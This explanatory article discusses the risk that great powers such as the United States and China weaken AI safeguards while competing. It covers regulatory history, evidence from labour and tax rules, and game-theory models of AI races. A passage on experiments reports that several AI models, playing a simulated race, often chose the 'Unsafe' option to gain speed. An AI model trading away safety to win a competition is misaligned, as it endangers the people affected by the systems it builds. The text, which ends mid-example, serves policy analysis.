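# Risks of a race to the bottom in AI governance between competing great powers

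## What a race to the bottom is, and when rival states can fall into one

A race to the bottom is competition in which each party lowers a standard because others might, leaving all of them below the level each would have chosen without the rivalry. Lawyers and economists developed the idea to describe governments that compete for business by relaxing company law, labour rights, pollution rules or taxes. Writers on AI later applied it to states, especially the United States and China, which both treat leadership in AI as a source of economic and military power. These writers worry about AI governance, meaning the laws, official policies, company commitments and international agreements that steer how people build and use AI. Safeguards are the rules, tests, rights and restraints that limit harm from AI, whether or not they slow development. If Washington and Beijing each drop safeguards for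 fear that the other will get ahead, both populations could end up with less protection than either government would otherwise have chosen, perhaps without either country gaining a lead.

Competition can also push standards up, in a race to the top, for example because a large market requires stricter rules or because states compete for moral standing. Whether standards rise or fall depends on what the competitors stand to gain and lose, as older disputes over company law and trade illustrate.

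### From company charters to AI

The reasoning behind a race to the bottom is older than the name. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, trace it to the French statesman Jacques Necker, who outlined it in 1788. The classic American account is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee, the 1933 case in which the Supreme Court struck down part of a Florida tax on chain stores. To explain why a state might want to restrain large companies, Brandeis (1933), in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis*, described how the states had stopped doing so.

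For much of the nineteenth century, American states capped a company's capital, restricted its purposes and debts, and did not let it own shares in other companies. Then New Jersey and some smaller states began to offer charters, the legal documents that create a company, on easy terms in return for fees. A firm could take a New Jersey charter and do all its business elsewhere. Brandeis described the resulting competition between states as a race "not of diligence but of laxity." New York abolished its $5 million cap on capital in 1890, after companies had begun to leave. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, reasoning that the firm would otherwise get one from New Jersey. Companies kept leaving, and in the first seven months of 1899, 1,336 corporations with combined authorised capital of over $2 billion took New Jersey charters.

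He also made a claim about motive that the later theory rests on. He argued that the big industrial states gave up their limits because they thought it futile to insist on limits that any company could escape by incorporating in another state, not because they had come to think the limits were bad policy.

New Jersey tightened its corporate law in 1913, and Delaware took over the business of chartering companies. In 1974 William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, updated Brandeis's argument in the *Yale Law Journal*. He described the states' competition as a race for the bottom, led by Delaware, and called for national minimum standards.

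Defenders of the system replied that competition between states improves company law. In the version that the Cato Institute published, managers must compete for investors' money, so they have to offer shareholders company law that keeps managers in check. Some history supports them. A footnote in the full U.S. Supreme Court text records that Arizona and South Dakota cut their terms so far that they attracted dubious companies, investors grew wary, and both states lost business. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, thought both camps had misunderstood the contest, because the main pressure on Delaware comes from the federal government, which can take over any issue that becomes important enough. Neither check carries over easily to great powers. Investors do not mark down a country for leaving its citizens exposed to unsafe AI as they marked down Arizona companies, and no federal government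 has authority over the United States and China.

### What each state would have done alone

To tell whether a government's weak AI rules result from a race, compare them with the rules it would have chosen, given the same technology and domestic politics, if it had nothing to win or lose from its rival's choice. Weak rules alone are not proof of a race, because a government may have them even without a rival. Its voters may not want strict ones, companies may have lobbied well, it may lack trained staff, or it may have considered a proposed rule and judged it useless.

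Nobody observes that baseline, so the evidence is always indirect. One kind of evidence is timing, as when New York acted after companies left. Another is the reasons officials give at the time, as with the General Electric charter. A third is when a state drops a safeguard in areas where its rival competes but keeps it in areas where the rival does not.

Whether there is a race to the bottom can also depend on the baseline. *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, by Im and McLaren, models governments that set labour standards while hosting parts of international supply chains. In the model, each country chooses stricter standards under globalisation than it would if it were closed to trade, because trade raises incomes and people with higher incomes want better standards. There is therefore no race to the bottom relative to a closed economy. But when more countries join the world economy,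 the added competition can push standards down, so there may be a race to the bottom relative to the period before they joined. In an earlier draft, Im and McLaren (2021) concluded that theory alone gives no reason to presume either result.

### The same choice with two sets of payoffs

A small example with invented numbers shows when rivalry pulls states below the baseline. States A and B each have one safeguard, such as a rule requiring developers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The rule is worth 2 points to the state that has it, because it prevents accidents at home. Without a rival, each state keeps the rule, since 2 is better than 0. With a rival, a state that drops the rule while the other keeps it gains a lead worth 3 points, and the other loses 3. If both drop it, neither gains a lead. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second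 is B's.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A drops it** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 3 by dropping it and 2 by keeping it. If B drops the rule, A gets 0 by dropping it and −1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping the rule whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If *v* is the value of the safeguard at home and *g* is the value of the lead, the condition for a race is 0 < *v* < *g*. If *v* is zero or less, the state would have dropped the rule anyway, so the baseline test fails. If *v* is larger than *g*, the state keeps the rule whatever its rival does.

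Now suppose a state that gets ahead alone gains only 1 point. The other numbers stay the same, so a state that falls behind still loses 3. The gain could be this small because the state that gets ahead loses foreign customers or its allies' trust, or because its hurried systems don't work well enough to give it much of an advantage.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
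| **A drops it** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps the rule, A now does best to keep it too (a payoff of 2 against 1). If B drops it, A still does best to drop it (0 against −1). It is therefore stable for both states to keep the rule or for both to drop it, and which outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose A thinks B will keep the rule with probability *p*. Keeping it is then worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, to A, and dropping it is worth *p*, so A keeps the rule only if *p* is above one half. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt.

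The two cases call for different remedies. In the assurance game, good information can be enough: inspectors who show each side that the other still has its rule remove the reason to drop it. In the prisoner's dilemma the same news does no good, because A wants to drop the rule even when it is certain that B has kept it. There the states need penalties, or a long future together. Suppose they face the choice again every year, and each threatens to drop its rule for good once the other does. A then compares 2 points every year with 3 points once and nothing afterwards. If A values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, keeping is worth 2/(1 − *d*), which is more than 3 whenever *d* is above one third. That is not a demanding condition. But it assumes that there will be later rounds, and a government that expects the first decisive lead in AI to be permanent does not think there will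 be. (Formal models of AI races add the risk of disaster and the number of competitors.)

### When the prize is power

New York lost when a company left for New Jersey, but a great power can lose to a rival without anything moving between them. A lead in AI is valuable to a state because its rival does not have it, and this changes the state's incentives even when the material stakes stay the same.

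Hostility can turn the assurance game in the second table, where trust was possible, back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state subtracts from its own payoff a fraction *w* of its rival's. If both keep the safeguard, each now rates the result at 2 − 2*w*. A state that drops it alone rates the result at 1 + *w*, since the other's loss now counts as a gain. Dropping the safeguard rates higher once *w* is above one third, so the states need not be very hostile for this to happen. At *w* = 1, each state cares only about the gap between their payoffs, and rates both keeping and both dropping at 0. The two governments then no longer see any loss in the race, though each population is still 2 points worse off than if both had kept the safeguard.

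Other differences make a race to the bottom less likely. Two great powers can watch each other more closely than fifty American states could. A great power that wants a lead can also hold its rival back, for instance through export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad, in this case mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. It can then pursue the lead without weakening its own safeguards, though the rival may respond by dropping some of its own.

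Because rival states compete for power, people often confuse a race to the bottom between them with an arms race. In an arms race, each side builds more or better weapons in response to the other. Two states can do that while testing every weapon thoroughly, in which case capability rises and no standard falls. An innovation race is a contest to invent something first, and it can also leave the rules unchanged. Two laboratories may compete for years under the same safety law. Either kind of race can put pressure on safeguards, but showing that a race to the bottom is happening requires comparing the safeguards themselves with the baseline, not just counting chips, models or drones.

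The security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950, concerns why states compete. Steps that one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Suppose state A builds an AI system to find weak points in its own computer networks. The same system could find weak points in state B's networks. B cannot tell what A intends, so it hurries to build one too, and A takes that as proof that it was right to worry, even though neither wanted to attack. If B skips its usual tests in order to catch up, and A then does the same, the security dilemma has produced a race to the bottom. But each can occur without the other. New York and New Jersey, for example, were in a race to the bottom even though New York never feared an attack from New Jersey.

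### What happened to labour, environmental and tax rules

Researchers have spent decades looking for races to the bottom between countries that compete for trade and investment. Their findings are mixed, and much of the disagreement is due to differences in method.

Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, used an index that scores 148 countries for each year from 1985 to 2002 on 37 kinds of labour-rights violation, such as restrictions on unions and strikes. They found that a country's score moved with the average score of all the others, with larger economies counting for more. When that average fell by one point, the country's score fell by 0.41 points. For the average country, a fall of one standard deviation elsewhere, about 2.4 points, went with a fall of 3.8% at home. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves, and stronger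 among countries whose standards were already weak. They interpreted it as a race to the bottom because scores were declining over the period, though scores could also move together in a race to the top. They reported the same main finding for 135 countries in the journal version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013).

The finding is somewhat fragile. It holds when the analysis includes a steady trend over time, but the link turns strongly negative when the analysis includes a separate effect for each year. Davies and Vadlamannati attribute this reversal to a bias in the second method. They also argue that politicians' belief that lower standards attract foreign investment is enough to start a race, even if that belief is wrong, and this point applies directly to AI.

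Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi thought it was premature to read such results as a race, because a country that moves with its neighbours may be copying their improvements. So they looked only at countries whose export competitors had let labour practices get worse from one year to the next. They measured competition by how similar two countries' exports were and how much the competitor sold. The estimated effect was 0.004 in a sample of 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and −0.025 in a sample of 144 countries from 1994 to 2010, neither distinguishable from zero. These results make a general race in labour standards harder to believe in, but they don't refute the earlier work outright, because it tested competition for foreign investment rather than for export markets.

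Wheeler (2001), in the World Bank paper *Racing to the Bottom?*, found that air was getting cleaner, when a race to the bottom in pollution rules should have made it dirtier everywhere. The average dust level in more than 50 Chinese cities fell from nearly 500 micrograms per cubic metre in 1987 to a little over 300 in 1995, while foreign investment in China grew. In Los Angeles, the level of finer particles fell by 32% between 1988 and 1997. Part of Wheeler's explanation was that pollution control costs most firms little, so they have little reason to move to escape it. Frankel (2003), in *The Environment and Globalization*, surveyed the statistical literature and also found little evidence that openness to trade undermines environmental regulation on average.

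Even where air has become cleaner, pollution might have fallen faster without the competition. *Stuck In the Mud?* (1997) hypothesises that governments competing for markets improve their environmental rules more slowly, but do not cut them. In 1999, Gareth Porter described standards in industrialising countries as "stuck at the bottom". This effect is usually called regulatory chill, and it is hard to detect because it consists of rules that nobody passed. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi looked for indirect evidence of it in labour rights by checking whether countries improved theirs after their competitors did, and found none.

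Taxes fit the theory better. Davies and Vadlamannati's review of earlier work reports some evidence that when one developed country cuts its tax rates, others cut theirs. A tax is a direct cost to a company, and profits are easier to move than factories. In July 2021, 130 countries backed a global minimum rate of corporate tax to stop countries undercutting one another, and in January 2025 the United States withdrew from the deal. Together, these cases suggest that a race needs a standard that is expensive to keep, or that politicians think is expensive. The whole argument about AI therefore depends on how much safeguards slow development.

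### The California effect

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known account of the opposite process, a race to the top, in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. He offered car emissions as the prime example in an interview with Woods (2022) for the American broadcaster NPR. Los Angeles had terrible air in the 1970s, and Congress let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country. California was too large a market for carmakers to give up. Once a company has designed a car that meets the strict limit, it may find it cheaper to sell that car everywhere than to make two versions. It then has a reason to want its competitors held to the same limit. Other states adopted California's rules.

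The California effect seems to be narrower than its reputation suggests. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked beyond cars to what firms in each state spent on reducing pollution in general from 1977 to 1994, and found that California played a minor role at best. That makes sense if the effect works through products, because California can refuse to admit a dirty car but has no similar power over a factory in Ohio.

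The same limit applies to AI. A country with a large market can require that any model sold there pass certain tests, and a foreign developer may decide to run those tests on every model it makes. But the country cannot set such conditions for a rival's army or secret police, because they do not need to sell anything there.

### Which AI safeguards could fall

The standards at risk in AI are more varied than a tax rate or a limit on exhaust fumes:

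- Safety rules, such as duties to test frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) before release, to report accidents, and to pay for harm. Dropping them saves developers time and money.
- Civil liberties, including limits on surveillance, censorship and the use of personal data. A government may come to regard them as a handicap if its rival's companies and security services work without them.
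- Military restraint, for instance a requirement that a person approve each use of force, or that a weapon pass long trials before troops receive it. The temptation is to react faster than the enemy.
- International commitments, from treaties to inspections and the exchange of information about accidents. A state may refuse new ones or leave old ones if it suspects the other side of cheating.

Rivals can see some of these restraints much better than others. Anyone can read a statute, but hardly anyone outside a defence ministry knows how long it tested a weapon. A state that would keep its restraint if its rival did therefore has little evidence for judging whether the rival will. Even a statute can mislead. Davies and Vadlamannati found that competition had a stronger effect on enforcement than on law, and a government can likewise keep an AI law on the books while dismissing the inspectors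 who enforce it.

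## Why rivals cut safety: the game-theory models

A developer can keep a rule or drop it entirely, but it can also test a little less than it should, and each small cut makes a disaster a little more likely. Game theorists who study AI races model this gradual choice. Their models show which facts about a rivalry would matter most, such as how hostile the rivals are, how close the race is and how much safety slows them down, but they cannot show that the United States and China are in a race to the bottom.

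### One race between two teams

Much of the later work builds on a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. A team can be a company or a state, and the race happens only once:

1. Chance gives each team a capability *c*, somewhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*.
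2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

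Enmity, *e*, is how much worse a team rates a rival's safe victory than its own. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and both know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The other team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it on average. Or it can overtake. Because it starts Δ behind, it can only win by setting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ. It will therefore overtake if

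*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues state the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 it gives:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The rows differ only in enmity, or how much the teams mind losing, while the technology and the lead stay the same. If enmity were zero, both teams would choose complete safety, so all of the lost safety is due to the rivalry. At an enmity of 0.5, complete safety on both sides would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the other team. Instead they get 0.4 and 0.2, so both are worse off, which makes this a race to the bottom in the strict sense. The leader cuts safety because its rival could overtake it, even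 if the rival never builds anything.

### More competitors and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when chance decides how capable each team is. The result depends on *µ*. Safety can change a score by at most 1, so when *µ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners and the race is safer. It also depends on the number of teams and on what they know. For *µ* = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

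| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every row here. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, each has an equal chance of winning. Cutting safety hurts a team only if it would have won anyway, which is less likely with five teams than with two. When everyone's capability is public, the race is dangerous when the gap between the top two teams is small, and that gap tends to shrink as more teams enter.

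The exception is that adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Such a team takes risks mainly when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With *µ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

The number of teams matters even in a contest between two great powers, because each may have several companies racing one another. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews recent models, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more competitors increases the share that goes to speed.

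Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is always safest in their model, because a team that cannot tell whether it is close to winning has less reason to gamble. They concluded that publishing capabilities can itself be hazardous. But they also found that when enmity and *µ* are both low, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

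### How luck changes the effect of information

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins, so when two teams are close, a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Research is rarely that predictable, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model a higher score only makes victory more likely, and a number *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much more likely. A state that leads by *k* points wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)). With a lead of 0.2, that is 73% when *m* is 5 and 98% when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

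When decisiveness is low, cutting safety barely raises a state's chance of winning, so both states stay careful. Risk usually rises as the race becomes more decisive. Beliefs about AI can therefore be dangerous even if they are wrong. A government convinced that progress is fast and certain will think that a small sacrifice of safety would greatly raise its chance of winning.

Luck also changes how public information about capabilities affects safety. Two states that can see each other's capabilities may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger when decisiveness is low, so openness is safer than secrecy. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, the second effect can outweigh the first. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, this happens once *m* reaches about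 6. Even then, the case for secrecy is weak, because in the limit where luck disappears, Armstrong's formulas put the risk in that example at about 49.5% with or without secrecy.

Three other results from this model bear on great powers. First, enmity can be high either because two states already dislike each other or because the technology would shift so much power that losing would be dangerous even to states on fairly good terms. Second, the race gets riskier if the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance by running its own hazardous tests, because each state then benefits less from its own care and so takes less. Third, a state that cares less about avoiding disasters makes its rival less careful too. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may care less about this than democracies, and in their model a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another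 democracy. The model assumes this difference between autocracies and democracies and does not test it.

### When safer technology raises the total risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper, found that better safety research can make a race less safe. Their model differs from Armstrong's mainly in that states can wait. In each period both states have some chance of learning more about the technology. Until one of them has mastered it, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

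In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state starts ahead, and the weaker version causes a disaster 5% of the time. What the states do depends on how dangerous the powerful version is:

- Below a risk of about 17%, both states deploy the powerful version at every stage.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can afford to hold off until it catches up.
- Above about 20%, the leader can hold off as well. If the other state catches up, both use the weaker version.

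These are the safest outcomes the model allows. If engineers reduce the risk of the powerful version from 21% to 16%, then, given the paper's other numbers, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because both states now think the powerful version is safe enough to use. This is called risk compensation. Further improvements reduce the total risk, since both states are already using the powerful version and cannot switch to a more dangerous one. Safety research is also more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states would have deployed the powerful version anyway.

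A lead makes the race safer in Armstrong's model, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, it can make the race either safer or more dangerous. When enmity is moderate, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state uses risky technology only if it catches up, so a wider gap reduces the danger. But a capable state facing a bitter rival gambles on risky technology when it is behind, because it expects to lose if it waits. Letting it catch up then makes a disaster less likely. This complicates the case for holding a rival back with export controls, though Stafford and colleagues warn against drawing general advice from it. Less enmity, by contrast, never makes the race more dangerous in their model.

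*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that have to buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. It calls the extra cost of making a system safe the "safety tax". In the model, a more powerful system is usually harder to make safe. Safety grows with the computing power spent on it at a rate *α*, performance grows at a rate *β*, and each gain in performance reduces safety at a rate *θ*. If a competitor multiplies all its computing power by some factor, it multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by that factor raised to the power *α* − *θβ*. More computing power therefore makes a disaster more likely when *θβ* is greater than *α*.

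With *α* and *β* both at 0.5, doubling everything improves the odds of safety by about 19% if *θ* is 0.5 and worsens them by about 16% if *θ* is 1.5. When the competitors are alike, cheaper computing power therefore lowers safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, and otherwise raises it. Nobody has good measurements of these numbers for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety grows with computing power than on how performance does.

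They also asked what happens when a government subsidises one competitor. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, especially if it brings two competitors closer together. A very large one brings the risk close to zero, because the favoured competitor gets so far ahead that it can spend freely on safety. Even helping the more careful competitor can raise the risk if it is only somewhat more careful than its rivals. A government can't count on subsidies to create a very large lead over another great power, because the other can respond with subsidies of its own.

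### Races that last

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each team makes only one decision. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a race with many rounds, in which teams copy strategies that have been doing well. In the main version, a setback hits only the team that took the risk. The model has no enmity, so teams want the prize but do not care who else gets it.

Suppose the race is short enough that the final prize outweighs anything a team earns on the way. A careless team moves *r* times as fast as a careful one but loses everything with probability *p*. If both teams are careful, each expects half the prize. If both are careless, they finish *r* times as fast, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − *p*. Each team's expected payoff per round is then (1 − *p*)*r* times what it would be if both were careful. Both teams are therefore better off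 if both are careful than if both are careless when *p* is above 1 − 1/*r*.

That does not mean they will be careful. A careless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. If a team thinks its rival is equally likely to be either, caution pays only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*r*), which is a much stricter condition. For a careless team that moves 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%:

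- Below 33%, taking the risk is better for both teams, and they take it. This is not a race to the bottom, because the precautions cost the teams more than they are worth to them.
- Between 33% and 78%, both would do better by being careful, but the pressure to win makes them careless. At a risk of 60%, each gets only 60% of what it could have had.
- Above 78%, the danger to itself is enough to keep each team careful.

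In Han and colleagues' model, regulation helps only in the middle range of risk. With more than two teams, that range grows, and in short races the safe range above it disappears. If the prize is very far off, careful teams usually do better, because steady earnings matter more and regulators have time to catch careless teams. The model can then produce too much caution. But it measures welfare only by the teams' own payoffs, so a risk that is worthwhile for the competitors may still be bad for the public.

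In a newer model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Disaster becomes possible once AI capability passes a safety threshold, which rises as safety research advances. If the danger above the threshold is low, the firms race forever. At intermediate levels of danger, it is stable for both firms to race and also for both to slow down, as in the assurance game between two states that will each keep a rule if the other does. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour slowing down. But under one of the paper's standard assumptions about how danger grows, racing remains a possible outcome even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development.

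*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that hidden capabilities make it harder for the two firms to keep slowing down together. Each needs to see, over time, that the other is still holding back. In a single race, by contrast, ignorance of capabilities may discourage risk-taking.

Rivals may also be able to escape the race by making a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models one in which the leader shares some discoveries and the other state agrees to stay out of the race for one kind of technology. No outside authority needs to enforce the deal, because each state does better by keeping it. When the reward for being ahead is high, however, the deal works only if the gap between the two states falls within certain limits.

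### Experiments with people and AI models

People do not always behave as game theory predicts, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid volunteers to play a race online. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. Each person played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner got a prize worth £2, which the players split if they tied. But a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of Unsafe choices to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

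In an average race of nine rounds with a prize of 100 points, two players who always chose Safe would expect about 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Always choosing Unsafe was therefore slightly better for a pair in the 10% group and much worse in the other two. Yet from the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups.

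Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's taste for gambling would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. When they looked for other patterns, they found that the rival's last move mattered most. In one analysis, the odds that a person chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to the other, but the evidence is not conclusive, because the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance in the statistical model they had planned in advance (*p* = 0.057).

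The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. In the most detailed analysis, falling behind was associated with more Unsafe choices, but the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.048) and was no longer significant when each player's first move was left out. In a simpler analysis, the estimate was in the opposite direction. A test for a race to the bottom also needs to show how careful people would have been without a rival, and this experiment cannot, because every participant had one.

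AI models have since played the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often, 17% of the time, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite most often, at 83%. Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time, and people 56%. Individual models were much more predictable than people, whose strategies varied widely.

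The researchers also tested races with three to five players. Contrary to a simple reading of Armstrong's model, adding players did not steadily increase Unsafe choices. For GPT-5-nano, the effect of falling behind depended on the prompt. When the prompt did not describe the company's leader, it chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was in front. When the prompt described a leader with a strong taste for risk, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was in front.

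It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed test to a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The researchers call their findings exploratory. The results are weak evidence about how governments behave, but they are a reason for caution if officials start using AI models to simulate a rival's decisions.

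### What the models leave out

All of these models treat a state as a single player with clear preferences. Real governments answer to voters, companies, armed forces and officials who want different things. The models can't represent a ministry that exaggerates a rival's progress to get a larger budget, or a company that does so to avoid a rule. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to including domestic politics by letting democracies and autocracies weigh disasters differently, but each state still has a single set of preferences.

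In Armstrong's model the race happens only once, which rules out inspections, threats and promises about future behaviour. The model is therefore a poor fit for a long competition in which states release one system after another. The models by Han, Stafford, and Fudenberg and Koh cover many rounds and leave more room for restraint.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster hurts every team equally, as a runaway AI or an accidental nuclear war might. But many failures would mainly hurt the careless country. A badly tested medical system, for example, harms that country's own patients first. Bearing more of the harm should make a government more careful, but it does not remove the problem. The middle range in Han's model exists even though only the careless team suffers. Stafford and colleagues' main findings also held in a version where the harm stays with the state that deploys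 the technology.

A broader limitation of these models is that they treat safety as one number, the chance of avoiding a disaster, and assume that more safety means less speed. This fits a rule on testing frontier AI systems fairly well, but not a restriction on police surveillance, which may have no effect on how fast a country develops AI. A rivalry can still lead a state to drop such a restriction, but the trade-off between safety and speed would not explain why.

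The models also hold the players' values fixed. If a model includes enmity, the modeller sets its level before the race begins, and nothing in the race can change it. Real rivals may come to hate or fear each other more as they compete. In Armstrong's model, with a lead of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 60%, with no change in the technology or in who is ahead.

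## How rivals define themselves against each other

Competition may change rivals' own values and rules as well as their opinions of each other. In mutual differentiation, rivals define their values and policies by contrast with each other, and so move apart. This can lead a country to reject a safeguard that does nothing to slow AI development, just because its rival has a similar one. It can also push a government to keep promises it has neglected for decades.

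### Bateson's two spirals

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson studied the Iatmul people of the Sepik River in New Guinea in the 1930s and noticed that many relationships there kept changing in one direction unless something stopped them. In 1935 he named this schismogenesis, from the Greek for creating a split, and in his book *Naven* (1936) he traced it to "cumulative interaction between individuals."

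Bateson described two forms of schismogenesis. In the symmetrical form, both sides do the same thing, and each does more of it because the other does. When one group of Iatmul men boasted, a rival group answered with a bigger boast, which the first then had to outdo. An arms race works the same way. In the complementary form, the two sides do different things that encourage each other. If one person is assertive and the other submits, the submission encourages more assertion, which leads to more submission. Bateson thought either form would break Iatmul society apart if nothing restrained it.

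In the 1930s, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson coined the term "schismogenesis" for the way people who live together define themselves against each other. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), David Graeber and David Wengrow applied the idea to neighbouring societies such as Athens and Sparta, which they thought had done the same.

For AI governance, a symmetrical spiral is more hopeful than a complementary one, because two states that measure themselves by the same standard can push each other to raise it as well as lower it. In a complementary spiral, strictness in one country encourages laxity in the other, and each government can point to its rival as proof that it chose correctly.

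### Why groups want to differ

People tend to favour their own group even when the groups are based on trivial differences. In experiments published in 1971, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues divided schoolboys in Bristol into groups on grounds such as whether they supposedly preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. Each boy then divided money between other boys whom he knew only by code number and group. The boys favoured their own group, and many gave their own group less than they could have in order to widen its lead over the other. The same preference for relative gain turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma earlier. Governments may behave differently from schoolboys, but the result suggests that people can want their group to stay ahead of another without any history of conflict between the two.

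Some scholars of international relations think that nations mostly work out who they are by comparison with others, while Felix Berenskoetter argues that they look first for a consistent story about their own past and future. The disagreement matters for safeguards. A country that limits police powers because of its own history has a reason to keep the limits whatever its rival does. If it limits them mainly to be unlike its rival, it may lose interest when the rival changes or collapses.

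A rival can also be useful to a divided country. In its 2022 National Security Strategy, the Biden administration observed that political passions sometimes tear "at the fabric of the nation" and that both parties supported competing with autocracies.

### When a safeguard marks the rival

Mutual differentiation can reach a particular law or policy in four steps:

1. People come to see the rival as the image of what their own country is not.
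2. They connect certain policies with the rival, whether or not those policies began there.
3. Supporting such a policy starts to look disloyal, so its supporters keep quiet or find another name for it. Whether it works becomes a secondary question.
4. Each side hears the other's most extreme statements and takes them as confirmation.

A few words from one official can shape how rivals define themselves against each other. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, then head of policy planning at the US State Department, called the contest with China a fight with "a really different civilization." She added that it was the first time the United States would face a great-power competitor that was "not Caucasian." Chinese state media called this racist Cold War rhetoric and quoted it for years.

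An invented example shows how this differs from a race for speed. A safeguard is again worth 2 points to the state that has it, and dropping it now brings no lead at all. But a government that has the same safeguard as its rival loses 3 points at home, because its opponents accuse it of copying the enemy. State A's payoffs are then:

| | B has the safeguard | B lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps it** | −1 | 2 |
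| **A drops it** | 0 | 0 |

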